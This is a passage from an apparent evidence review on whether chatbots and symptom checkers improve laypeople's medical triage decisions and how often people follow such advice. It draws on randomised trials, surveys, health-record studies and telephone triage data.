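The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. With GPT-4o as the adviser, real people scored only about three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. The relationship was about as weak for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+, and in both cases it could be due to chance. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten got the disposition right or all ten got it wrong.

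Simulated patients have since become more elaborate. *MedPI* (2026), a test of how AI systems deal with patients, simulates patients who get confused by unexplained jargon, resist intrusive questions and decide when to disclose things based on how much they trust the doctor. The paper presents this behaviour as evidence of realism. Such patients probably make a test harder, and they can expose a model's weak points. But even lifelike simulated patients can go wrong in different cases from real people. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test both on the same cases, as Bean and colleagues did.

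### A symptom checker that helped and a chatbot that did not

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial comparing an LLM with a symptom checker, which the Oxford experiment did not include. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany who were not medical professionals. Each read one of 27 vignettes, written by real patients while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then answered again after seeing advice, which came from ChatGPT for about half of them and from Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests, for the rest.

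Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Kopka and colleagues also reported accuracy for each level of care in the paper's preprint.

| Correct level | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
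| Doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could treat at home. Before seeing any advice, participants sent most of these patients to a doctor, but some chose home care after seeing Ada's advice. ChatGPT had the opposite effect. Of the participants who saw its advice, 13% switched to a more urgent level of care and 4% to a less urgent one.

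The overall score with ChatGPT may therefore have stayed the same because people became better at spotting emergencies but worse at recognising what they could treat themselves. Few participants saw an emergency case, so the improvement in emergencies could be chance for both tools. If it is real, a patient with a dangerous illness would be better off with ChatGPT's advice than without it.

Most participants kept their first choice after seeing the advice, 73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT. One reason is that a recommendation to see a doctor doesn't change the decision of someone who already planned to see one. Writing about later ChatGPT models in HealthCapital, Kopka similarly argues that a tool that mostly recommends seeing a doctor has little effect on decisions and may add unnecessary visits.

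The preprint also gives the share of people who started with a wrong answer, saw correct advice and switched to the right answer (37% for Ada and 57% for ChatGPT). These figures are best not used, because the counts behind the one for Ada are inconsistent. It is based on 170 people who were wrong at the start, but if 53.2% of the 301 people in that group were right, only about 141 can have been wrong.

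In this trial, the researchers entered the symptoms into both tools themselves and showed participants the results, so participants could not leave anything out. ChatGPT's failure to help must therefore be due to its advice or to how participants responded to it. For the same reason, we can't tell how much of Ada's benefit would remain if people had to answer its questions themselves. Its set questions should prevent some omissions, but people can misunderstand a question or answer carelessly.

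The team also interviewed 24 people who used one of the tools directly. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses, so they decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Long and mixed replies made people in these interviews more cautious, whereas in the Oxford experiment such replies were associated with answers that missed the relevant condition.

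The two studies also found opposite errors among people without a chatbot. The Oxford controls tended to underestimate urgency, while the German participants sent most self-care cases to a doctor. The choice of cases probably explains much of this difference, because a set with several serious illnesses gives people more chances to underestimate urgency, and fewer to overestimate it, than a set of everyday complaints.

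### Old models, acted illness and paid participants

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responds to the Oxford results by saying the company has phased out the model in the study. The spokesperson also cites internal data showing that many newer models are much less likely to make common errors, including in potentially urgent situations.

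More medical knowledge would do little to help with naming conditions, because the 2024 models already named a relevant one in 95% of cases when they had the full facts. To help with this, newer models would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers. The old models were often wrong about the level of care even with the full facts, so a model with better judgement could help there without any change in how it talks to people. But in the vignette tests, newer models have not steadily improved at choosing the level of care.

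Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. One of the team, a GP, goes further in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. The essay does not name any such study, and one that tested models without users would not show whether real users do better with newer models.

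The acted scenarios are a more serious weakness. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, told The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently when the illness is their own. Real patients might therefore do better or worse than the participants did. Someone in pain can answer questions that no scenario covers, and has more reason to take the conversation seriously. But that person may also be frightened or confused, and doesn't have the written summary of all the relevant facts that the Oxford participants were given. Even with that summary, many participants left some facts out.

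Motivation also matters, and some of the Oxford team's participants, who were paid £2.25 each, probably hurried. Hurrying would lower scores in every group, so it cannot easily explain why chatbot users did no better than controls. But it may have lowered chatbot users' scores more, because a chatbot's advice depends on what the user types, while a web page can be read at a glance. Hurrying could also explain part of the gap between people and models, since a model processes the whole scenario. Kopka and colleagues offered a small bonus for a correct final answer, and ChatGPT's advice still did not improve accuracy.

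The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* adds the objection that the Oxford participants reached the models through an API, a connection programmers use to build their own software. A company's own app may add instructions or features that change how the model replies.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Newer studies do not settle this, but some show that people can gain a great deal from an LLM in the right conditions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without an LLM. Students with an LLM got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, while those without one got 32.4% right. In one case, 85.3% of the students with an LLM correctly diagnosed a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and none of the others did.

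Medical students know which details to pass on and can recognise a sensible answer, and the Oxford participants struggled with both. The students' cases were also harder to solve by other means. Bean and colleagues used common conditions, which a search engine handles well, and acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones. However, the students were looking for a diagnosis, and they might have gained less if they had been choosing a level of care.

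Developers are also trying to make models better at taking a medical history. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) is about the benefits of having a model seek context, and *SymptomAI* (2026) is about a conversational agent for assessing everyday symptoms. Google has tried a history-taking chatbot on real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can interview sick people safely. But the study took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether patients gave the chatbot as much information as they would have given a nurse.

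A much larger trial in China could measure the gap directly. Its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes 6,360 participants who each read one of 48 vignettes and chose between four levels of care. They then consulted either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, and chose again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians and to four models working alone, including both DeepSeek models. They can therefore compare participants' choices before and after using a model with the choices of search engine users and of the models alone, all on the same cases.

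The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, or under three minutes in the search group. This removes careless participants, but it may remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and leave people there who could be more patient than those in the search group. Any comparison of the two groups' results will need to take this into account.

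## How many people say they follow the advice

Suppose 100 people with a bad cough ask a chatbot what to do, and it tells all of them to see a doctor. Seventy had already decided to go, and they do. Of the other 30, ten change their minds and go as well. Eighty people have followed the advice, but it influenced only ten of them.

If none of the 100 had planned to see a doctor, the same 80% following rate would mean that the chatbot had changed 80 decisions. In practice, the advice probably matches what people already planned very often, because people tend to consult these tools when they are already thinking of getting help, and the tools mostly recommend seeing a doctor.

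To measure influence, researchers need to know what people would have done without the advice. They can ask people about their plans before and after the advice, compare them with a similar group that got none, or ask them later what they would otherwise have done. Many studies do none of these and report only how many people followed the advice. Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and it does not always match health records.

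### A trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of what people do after a chatbot advises them. The trial was led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population, and each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed its advice.

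Before the conversation, participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their lives. The health questions covered topics such as poor sleep, weight and unexplained pain. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with versions of the chatbot whose instructions differed in how much they stressed safety, whether they called for specific, practical advice, and whether they included personal information about the participant. The ninth group, a control, talked about a hobby or interest.

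At follow-up, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

The control group had advice to follow because GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the subject. In the conversations about hobbies, it gave about four pieces of advice in every ten exchanges, and nearly six in ten people reported following its suggestions. Some probably would have done the same thing anyway, some suggestions were probably easy to carry out, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. The same could be true of the people who discussed a personal problem, so the 75.6% is less impressive than it looks.

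People reported following advice about a problem more often than advice about a hobby, by 16 percentage points (plausible range 10 to 22). Luettgau and colleagues describe the high rate of following advice as substantial influence on behaviour, but the trial did not measure how much the chatbot changed what people did. That would have required a group with the same problems and no chatbot, to find out how many of them started exercising or called a doctor on their own.

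In a separate analysis by topic, 73.0% of people who discussed health said they followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow it for very severe problems, though 62% still did. A language model also rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. These ratings had no clear relationship with whether people followed the advice, and people reported following more than 60% of the advice with the highest stakes.

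Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people do not become more careful when more depends on the advice. But following advice is only a mistake if the advice is bad, and a later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. A filter had checked every message before it reached the participant. The concern applies more to ordinary chatbots, which do not have this filter.

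### Whether personal information makes people follow more

When the chatbot had personal information about the participant, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is small, and the range of plausible values only just excludes zero. The information was demographic details and questionnaire answers, so the difference might be larger for a chatbot with access to months of past conversations.

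Personalisation might also make people less willing to take a chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version had no information about them, another had a summary of a survey they had completed, and a third had summaries of their earlier conversations. After the first day, people with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people with the version that had no information about them.

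On that first day, however, the third version had no earlier conversations to draw on. Its instructions did tell it to personalise its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups over the five days, and the gap narrowed considerably. Neither trial gave the chatbot medical records, so neither tested whether people are more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that can read their own records.

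### Following the advice did not improve well-being

Luettgau's trial is unusual because it also measured participants' well-being, using a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and social life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores.

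People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not, but this does not show that the advice worked. The control group, which got advice about hobbies, showed the same pattern, and the gap there was if anything larger. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. Some people may also report following the advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

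Here too, people whose chatbot had their personal information scored slightly higher at follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the control group. The researchers also checked for harm to a minority that the averages could mask. Between 6% and 8% of each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up, and the rates were similar whatever people had talked about.

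The control group also had a friendly conversation with GPT-4o, so the trial does not show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. A broad score after two or three weeks could also miss a large benefit to a few people. Still, most people who received advice reported following it, and on average they did no better than the group that talked about something else.

The 73.0% for health topics is a poor estimate of how many people would go to hospital on a chatbot's advice. The study looked at general personal advice rather than triage, it did not select participants for being ill, and most of their problems were not urgent. Trying a new bedtime routine takes little effort and is easy to abandon, whereas going to an emergency department can take a whole night and is expensive in many countries.

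### What users of triage tools report

There are few figures for care-seeking advice, and most come from older tools. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found only two that covered whether patients complied with the advice. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* (Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven, 2023) later found a few more. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* (Miller, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) also cites a survey of Americans who had used a symptom checker called Isabel. The table combines results from all three papers.

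| Tool | What people reported | Respondents | Share following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web triage tool, Netherlands | What they had done | 35 | 57% |
| Triage app, Netherlands | What they intended to do | 4,456 | 65% |
| Isabel, United States (only people it sent to an emergency department) | What they had done | 26 | 54% |
| NHS 111 online, England | Whether they complied | 3,728 | 67.5% |
| NHS 111 by telephone, England | Whether they complied | 795 | 88% |

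The 57% for the Dutch web tool is 20 people out of 35. Of the 192 patients who were asked about their intentions, only these 35 answered the later survey about what they did. The true figure for all 192 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the others followed the advice, to 92%, if all of them did. The tool advised people to visit a doctor in 85% of cases, including some that were suitable for self-care. Many of the 20 may have been planning a visit already.

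The survey of the Dutch app is much larger, but it covers only intentions. Of the people the app told to see their own GP during office hours, 75% intended to do so. The figure was 67% for self-care advice, 61% for advice to use an out-of-hours service, and 56% for advice to wait and see. These differences could partly reflect what people wanted to hear, since those who open a triage app are often already considering a visit to the GP, and few hope to be told to wait.

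In the Dutch web study, patients who intended to comply were more likely to say afterwards that they had, and Luettgau and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. But both groups of researchers compared what people said they intended to do with what the same people later said they had done.

The two NHS figures are the most useful comparison in the table because both versions of the service cover the same country and the same kinds of problem. About one in three online users did not comply, compared with about one in eight callers. People may be more willing to do what a person tells them, but the two groups may also have differed, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the website or the telephone, and the reviews found that online tools attract younger and more educated users.

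The telephone service can also arrange care directly. In September 2018, 13.2% of its calls ended with the service sending an ambulance, according to figures that Chambers and colleagues quote. Those callers comply by waiting at home. A website user with the same symptoms might have to phone for an ambulance, and could decide not to.

A chatbot converses more like the person on the telephone, but it usually leaves the user to arrange the care, as the website does. We cannot tell from these figures whether the share of people who say they follow a chatbot's advice would be closer to the share for the telephone or for the website.

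### Emergency advice

People seem less likely to follow advice when it is to seek emergency care. When the NHS tested four online triage systems in 2017, researchers asked users in two regions what they intended to do. Most planned to do what the system recommended, but Chambers and colleagues report that people told to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department were more likely to choose something else, usually a GP. The evaluation did not include numbers. In the Isabel survey, 12 of the 26 people advised to seek emergency care did not go.

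An average following rate can therefore overstate how many people follow advice when delay is most dangerous. If a tool advises 100 people to see a GP and 75 do, and advises ten to go to hospital and five do, the overall rate is 73%, but half of the people with possible emergencies have not gone to hospital.

Some of those people may have been right to stay away. Symptom checkers tend to recommend more urgent care than people need, and a person may know that their pain has begun to ease. Neither study established which patients needed emergency care, so we can't tell how many of these refusals were dangerous and how many avoided an unnecessary trip.

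### When the advice contradicts the person

If a study gives everyone advice they disagree with, its figures don't include people who already agreed with the advice. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) did this with 494 people in the United States who had no professional medical training. Each participant read a description of a man with itchy, scaly, smelly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed health care or could look after himself.

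Participants then saw a results page from a mock symptom checker, which always contradicted their initial choice. If they had chosen self-care, the page suggested psoriasis and recommended seeing a professional. If they had chosen health care, it suggested athlete's foot (the correct diagnosis) and advised that self-care was enough. In their final decision, 77.7% switched to the tool's advice.

The direction of the advice made little difference to how many people changed their answer. Of the participants who had first chosen self-care, 76.5% switched to seeking care, and 79.7% of those who had first chosen to seek care switched to self-care. Of the 34 people who had said they were 100% certain of their first answer, 19 changed it.

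Nobody in this trial could follow the advice just by keeping to an existing plan, so the 77.7% is a much better measure of the advice's influence than the other following rates. It may still overstate that influence, because a few people might have changed their minds anyway, and the trial had no group that reconsidered the case without seeing advice.

The result probably overstates how easily a tool can change a real patient's mind. The researchers chose this vignette because people in an earlier test had split about evenly over it, and neither answer would put the man in danger. Participants also earned a small bonus if their final answer was correct, and they could reasonably have assumed that the app knew more than they did. A person who has decided to stay at home with chest pain has stronger reasons for that decision than the participants had for theirs, and has to do more to change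 it than click a different answer.

Real advice also often agrees with what people already intended to do, which is one reason most participants in the German trial of ChatGPT and Ada kept their first choice. Even people who are easily persuaded when a tool disagrees with them may therefore rarely change their plans.

### Plans before and after a symptom checker

Buoy is a symptom checker that interviews people in a chat window. In 2018 it asked users at the start and end of the interview where they intended to seek care. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) analysed 158,083 of these interviews. In about 91,000 of them, the user had a definite plan both times. The plan stayed at the same level of urgency in 65% of these cases, became less urgent in 32% and more urgent in 4%.

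The participants were dealing with their own symptoms or a relative's, so the study is more realistic than a vignette experiment. But only the second question offered self-treatment and "watch and wait" as answers. Someone who had planned from the start to stay at home could only say so at the end, and would then count as having moved to less urgent care. Some unknown part of the 32% is therefore not a change of plan.

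The study also did not compare people's plans with Buoy's recommendations, so someone whose plan became less urgent may have been following the advice or ignoring it. It included only 12% of the encounters in the period, because most users did not answer both questions. Those who did may have taken the advice more seriously than those who did not.

The analysis of changed plans left out people who were unsure. The share of users who did not know where to seek care fell from 34% at the start to 21% by the end. A triage tool may help these users most, since they have no existing plan to change, but they can become more certain without making a better choice.

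Miller and colleagues asked a similar question much later in the process. Between November 2017 and January 2018, 523 patients at a London GP practice tried Ada in the waiting room, then reported whether it had changed their decision about what to do. Of the 494 who answered, 86.0% said it had not. Another 12.8% said they would have chosen something less urgent, split about evenly among self-care, a pharmacy and a later appointment. Six people (1.2%) said they would have gone to an emergency department instead.

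Younger patients were more open to changing their plans. Among those aged 18 to 24, 22% said Ada had changed their decision, compared with none of the 28 patients aged 70 or over who answered.

The study probably underestimates how much Ada could influence people earlier on. Its patients had already made the journey and were about to see a doctor, so they had little reason to change their minds, and it left out everyone who would have used Ada at home and stayed there. Other features of the study could have pushed the result up. Ada's staff invited the patients to take part, its maker employed some of the authors, and it is easier to say you would have stayed at home than to do it.

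The share of people who changed their plans was 14% in the waiting room, 35% with Buoy and 78% with the mock app. The figures differ so much mainly because the researchers asked at different moments and, with the mock app, guaranteed a disagreement. None of the three tools was a general chatbot. The closest figure for an LLM is 17%, for ChatGPT in the German trial.

### Visits that chatbot users say they skipped

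Recent American surveys cover real decisions and current AI tools. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four US adults have used AI for health information or advice. More than half of recent users did so before or after seeing a doctor, so they used it in addition to medical care. The order matters because a chatbot can influence whether someone makes an appointment only if the person consults it first.

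Gallup and West Health ran a survey at the end of 2025 and found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. They asked whether people had not seen a provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of the AI's information or advice, so someone who had never planned to see a doctor should answer no.

Even so, few people know for certain what they would have done last month in different circumstances. Cost also makes the answers harder to interpret. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users said they turned to AI because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not pay. Someone who stayed home after a reassuring reply may give the chatbot as the reason when the price would have kept them away anyway.

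Gallup estimates that the 14% represents about 14 million adults. But West Health estimates that about 66 million adults have ever used AI for their health, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. The two estimates are presumably based on different definitions of a user, so the percentage is safer to quote than the total.

The 14% figure also doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Both someone who saved a trip by treating a cold at home and someone in danger from staying home with appendicitis would answer yes.

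In a KFF poll from early 2026, reported by PBS, about 80% of US adults said they had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about 30% said they had sought it from AI. At least a third of the AI users must therefore have also consulted a professional, and the real share is probably much higher. But a person may have asked a chatbot about a rash and a doctor about a knee, so we can't tell from these totals how many people saw a doctor about the problem they had described to the chatbot.

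Chatbots can also lead people to see a doctor when they otherwise would not have. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 22% of users in the Gallup survey believed AI had helped them identify a problem sooner. Some of them may have made an appointment as a result. To tell whether AI leads to more visits or fewer, researchers would need to count these extra appointments as well as the ones people skipped.

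## What health records show patients did

Health records can confirm that a patient went to hospital after a tool advised it, without relying on the patient's own account, which may be skewed by poor memory or a wish to please the researcher. They are worse at confirming that a patient did not seek care, because someone who recovered at home and someone who visited a clinic outside the researchers' data look the same in the records.

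The most detailed study of this kind followed users of a symptom checker, and the largest ones followed callers to telephone lines.

### A symptom checker inside a hospital network's app

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) describes ESSENCE, a study that ran from November 2023 to October 2024 at CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Through CUF's app, patients could open Ada, the symptom checker that improved people's choices in the German vignette trial. The researchers told them not to use Ada in an emergency.

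Patients first said where they planned to seek care. They then answered Ada's questions, read its report and said again where they planned to go. The report listed likely conditions and recommended a level of care for each and for the case as a whole. The app showed buttons that led to services such as a video consultation only after patients had stated their plans for the second time. The researchers searched CUF's records for any visit in the next 14 days and emailed a survey to patients with no recorded visit.

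Three senior CUF doctors later read the notes of each visit and decided whether the patient had needed self-care, primary care, a specialist or emergency care. They did not know what Ada had recommended or what the patient had planned. The researchers could then check the advice, the plan and the visit against the same decisions.

Most of the people invited never got that far.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
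| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an invitation | 33,746 | |
| Agreed to take part | 20,387 | 60% |
| Stated a plan and finished Ada's interview | 16,159 | 79% |
| Went on to the questions after the report | 4,812 | 30% |
| Shared their report with CUF | 1,533 | 32% |
| Enrolled, once the team had removed test cases and duplicates | 1,470 | 96% |
| Had a known outcome (a visit or home care) | 721 | 49% |

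Sharing a report with a CUF doctor mostly makes sense for someone who intends to see one. Only 7.4% of the enrolled patients had planned to manage at home, compared with 13.7% of everyone who finished the interview, and a smaller share were unsure what to do. ESSENCE therefore mainly studied people who already wanted a doctor and were deciding which kind to see, so it provides little evidence of how often a symptom checker's advice persuades people to stay at home.

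For 529 of the 721 patients, the researchers found out what happened from CUF's records. The other 192 reported it themselves, so about a quarter of this evidence has the same weakness as a survey.

### The care was better than the plans

The table shows how often the advice, the plans and the care matched the doctors' judgement among patients who saw a doctor outside an emergency department.

| What the doctors' judgement was compared with | Patients | Appropriate |
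| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's plan before using Ada | 363 | 30.0% |
| Ada's advice on urgency | 385 | 77.0% |
| The patient's plan after reading the report | 363 | 35.3% |
| The care the patient actually got | 382 | 64.4% |

Reading the report raised the share of appropriate plans by only five percentage points. The share of people whose care was appropriate at the visit was another 29 points higher, which would be unlikely if the advice worked by improving plans that people then carried out.

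People often did something other than what they had planned. Among the 659 patients whose plans and actions the researchers knew, 45.4% did what they had said they would do after reading the report. Another 31.7% chose something less urgent, 18.5% chose something more urgent, and the rest had been unsure.

Some of the matches would have happened by chance, because a few options were very popular. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and allows for this. It is 0 if two things match only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always match. Here, chance alone would have produced a match about 28% of the time. The actual rate was 17 points higher, out of a possible 72, which gives a kappa of 0.24. Knowing what patients planned therefore helped only a little in predicting what they did, even though they had stated the plan at most two weeks earlier. This is a reason to be wary of studies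 that rely only on what people say they intend to do.

Most of the change was in which type of doctor patients saw. Of the tracked patients, 49.7% had originally planned to see a specialist, but only 29.8% did. Only 16.3% had planned to see a primary care doctor, but 42.1% did. ESSENCE counts a move from a specialist to a primary care doctor as a move to less urgent care, even if the patient was seen just as quickly.

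### Whether advice or convenience moved people

Cotte and colleagues think the booking options probably had a strong influence. Someone who had planned to see a specialist the following week could quickly book a video call with a primary care doctor for the same day instead. Many patients used the video consultations and same-day appointments, and 211 of the 721 tracked patients had a virtual visit.

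The order of the questions fits this explanation, because patients saw the buttons after stating their second plan and before getting care. But in that interval, symptoms also got better or worse, relatives gave their opinions, and some specialists presumably had no free appointments. Patients may also have reconsidered Ada's report and decided to follow it.

The researchers could not separate Ada's effect from that of the booking options, because they did not know which buttons patients saw or pressed, and everyone who enrolled had to click through the care options. They therefore attribute the changes to both together. To separate the effects, they suggest experiments that vary parts of the app, such as showing the booking options to only some patients.

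The study also had no control group, so even the combined effect is uncertain. Patients who opened CUF's app without Ada might also have planned to see a specialist and then seen the first available doctor instead.

One of the study's analyses gives weak evidence that the quality of the advice hardly mattered. In a statistical model of 479 patients, those with an appropriate plan after reading the report had 2.84 times the odds of getting appropriate care. Whether Ada's advice had been appropriate made no clear difference. However, the model compared patients whose plans were equally good, so it would miss any benefit that came from good advice improving those plans. The model also explained very little of the variation between patients.

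Cotte and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same model. They argue that the report itself must have helped patients with appropriate plans, because patients stated their second plan before they saw any booking options. The report may have helped some of them, but the five-point improvement in plans limits the possible size of that benefit.

### Problems with the ratings

The figures of 77.0% for the advice and 35.3% for the plans may not measure the same thing. Ada's overall recommendation could be self-care, a pharmacy, primary care within various time frames, emergency care or an ambulance, but not a specialist. Patients could choose a specialist when they stated their plans, and more than half did.

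Suppose a patient has had earache for a week. Ada recommends primary care within two or three days, and the patient plans to see an ear specialist the day after tomorrow. If the doctors decide that primary care was the right level, Ada's advice counts as appropriate and the patient's plan does not, although the urgency was right in both. Cases like this could explain much of the apparent drop in appropriateness from Ada's advice to patients' plans, and much of the apparent recovery when patients went to primary care instead.

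The doctors could rate only patients who had seen a health professional, because they had no notes on the 50 who managed at home. Many of those 50 had probably made a sensible choice, and Cotte and colleagues expect that including them would have raised the share of appropriate care. It might have, but the ratings would also leave out anyone who stayed at home with a serious illness.

The researchers also do not report hiding from the doctors where each visit took place. Notes from a primary care appointment usually make clear that a primary care doctor wrote them, and a reader may assume that a patient who got satisfactory treatment there had gone to the right place. This would make the actual care look better than the plans.

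Ten of the eleven authors worked for Ada's maker or for CUF, and the doctors who rated the visits were from CUF. An Ada employee did the statistical analysis, and a statistician at CUF's academic centre checked it. Both companies benefit if the app appears to direct patients well. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the article openly discloses the missing control group and the selection of patients. But nobody without a stake in the result has repeated the study.

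### Emergency visits did not fall

In the ESSENCE article, 13.4% of the tracked patients had originally planned to seek emergency care, and 21.2% sought it. The article's discussion section describes a reduction in emergency visits, which the results do not show.

Part of the rise may come from how visits were recorded, because going to CUF's emergency department left a record and staying home did not. If none of the 749 untracked patients went to an emergency department, the 152 known visitors would make up 10.3% of everyone enrolled, only slightly more than the 9.4% who had planned to go.

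Some patients sought more urgent care than they had planned, and others sought less urgent care. Of the 96 tracked patients who had planned to seek emergency care, 37 went elsewhere. The doctors could rate 29 of these and thought that 27 had not needed an emergency department. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but both saw a different kind of doctor.

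An emergency department visit was not part of the original plan for 93 of the people who went. The doctors rated 132 emergency visits and considered 95 appropriate, including 54 by people who had not originally planned to go. Ada had recommended emergency care before 39 of the 132 visits, so many of the people who went were not following its advice. The doctors rated 82% of those 39 visits appropriate, compared with 68% of the rest. Their standard was fairly generous, since a visit also counted as appropriate if the patient had a test or treatment that only the emergency department could provide.

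The study offers only limited reassurance about safety. Of 207 patients who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five (2.4%) later needed an emergency department, while 9.8% of patients who went straight to an emergency department had to return. But only 37 of the 207 had planned to seek emergency care, and most of the others had switched from a specialist to a primary care doctor, so the 207 were probably less ill to begin with. CUF's records also miss many hospital admissions, because patients often go to public hospitals to avoid the large deposit that private ones ask for.

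### What callers did after telephone advice

Researchers have far more records from telephone advice lines. On England's NHS 111 line, call handlers without clinical training ask questions selected by a computer program, which makes the service a little like a symptom checker. Clinicians take over some of the calls.

Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked NHS 111 calls in London between 2013 and 2017 to records from ambulances, emergency departments, walk-in centres and out-of-hours GPs. They counted callers as following the advice if the next service they used was the recommended one, or if they used no service after being advised to care for themselves. By this measure, callers followed the advice in 49% of the 759,138 calls in the main analysis.

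That is far below the 88% of NHS 111 callers who said in a survey that they had followed the advice. Some people probably exaggerate in surveys, but much of the difference arises because the records don't include ordinary daytime GP appointments. If a call handler told someone on Sunday evening to see their GP and they went on Monday morning, the researchers counted them as ignoring the advice. More than half of the calls in the analysis ended with advice to seek primary or community care. Without those calls, the share of callers who followed the advice rises to 67%.

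The same gap can make people seem to follow advice more often than they did. A caller who got self-care advice but saw their GP the next day was counted as following it. The advice was also missing from two thirds of the records, and nobody knows whether those callers behaved differently.

In Australia, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) matched 11,088 calls to a national nurse line with hospital records and with the public health insurer's claims for doctors' fees, which show visits to GPs. When a nurse advised seeing a doctor within a day, patients saw one or went to hospital after 65% of those calls. The patients were older people who had volunteered for a long-term health study, so they may have been more conscientious than most.

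*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in England's Yorkshire and Humber region to emergency department visits within 48 hours. *Evaluation of the performance of telephone triage service* (Vainio, Eklund and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for a nurse line in Vantaa, Finland. The table also includes a Canadian nurse line and the pooled results of earlier studies, both of which Tran and colleagues cite.

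| Service | Went to an emergency department as advised | Saw a doctor as advised | Used no service after self-care advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHS 111, London | 42% | 35% (daytime GP visits missing) | 83% |
| NHS 111, Yorkshire and Humber | 69% | Not known | 82% (emergency visits only) |
| Nurse line, Australia | 69% | 65% | 78% |
| Nurse line, Canada | 52% | 43% | 84% |
| Nurse line, Finland | 51% | Not known | Not known |
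| Earlier studies, pooled | 63% | 44% | 79% |

People seem to follow self-care advice most often. It takes the least effort, and researchers can easily miss when people don't follow it. Between 31% and 58% of people advised to go to an emergency department were not counted as having gone, though some may have gone somewhere the records did not cover.

*The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* summarises several reviews. One of them found higher rates of patients following advice, with medians of 75% for urgent care, 66% for seeing a doctor and 77% for self-care. Two of the reviews found that rates were slightly higher when patients reported what they did than when researchers used providers' data.

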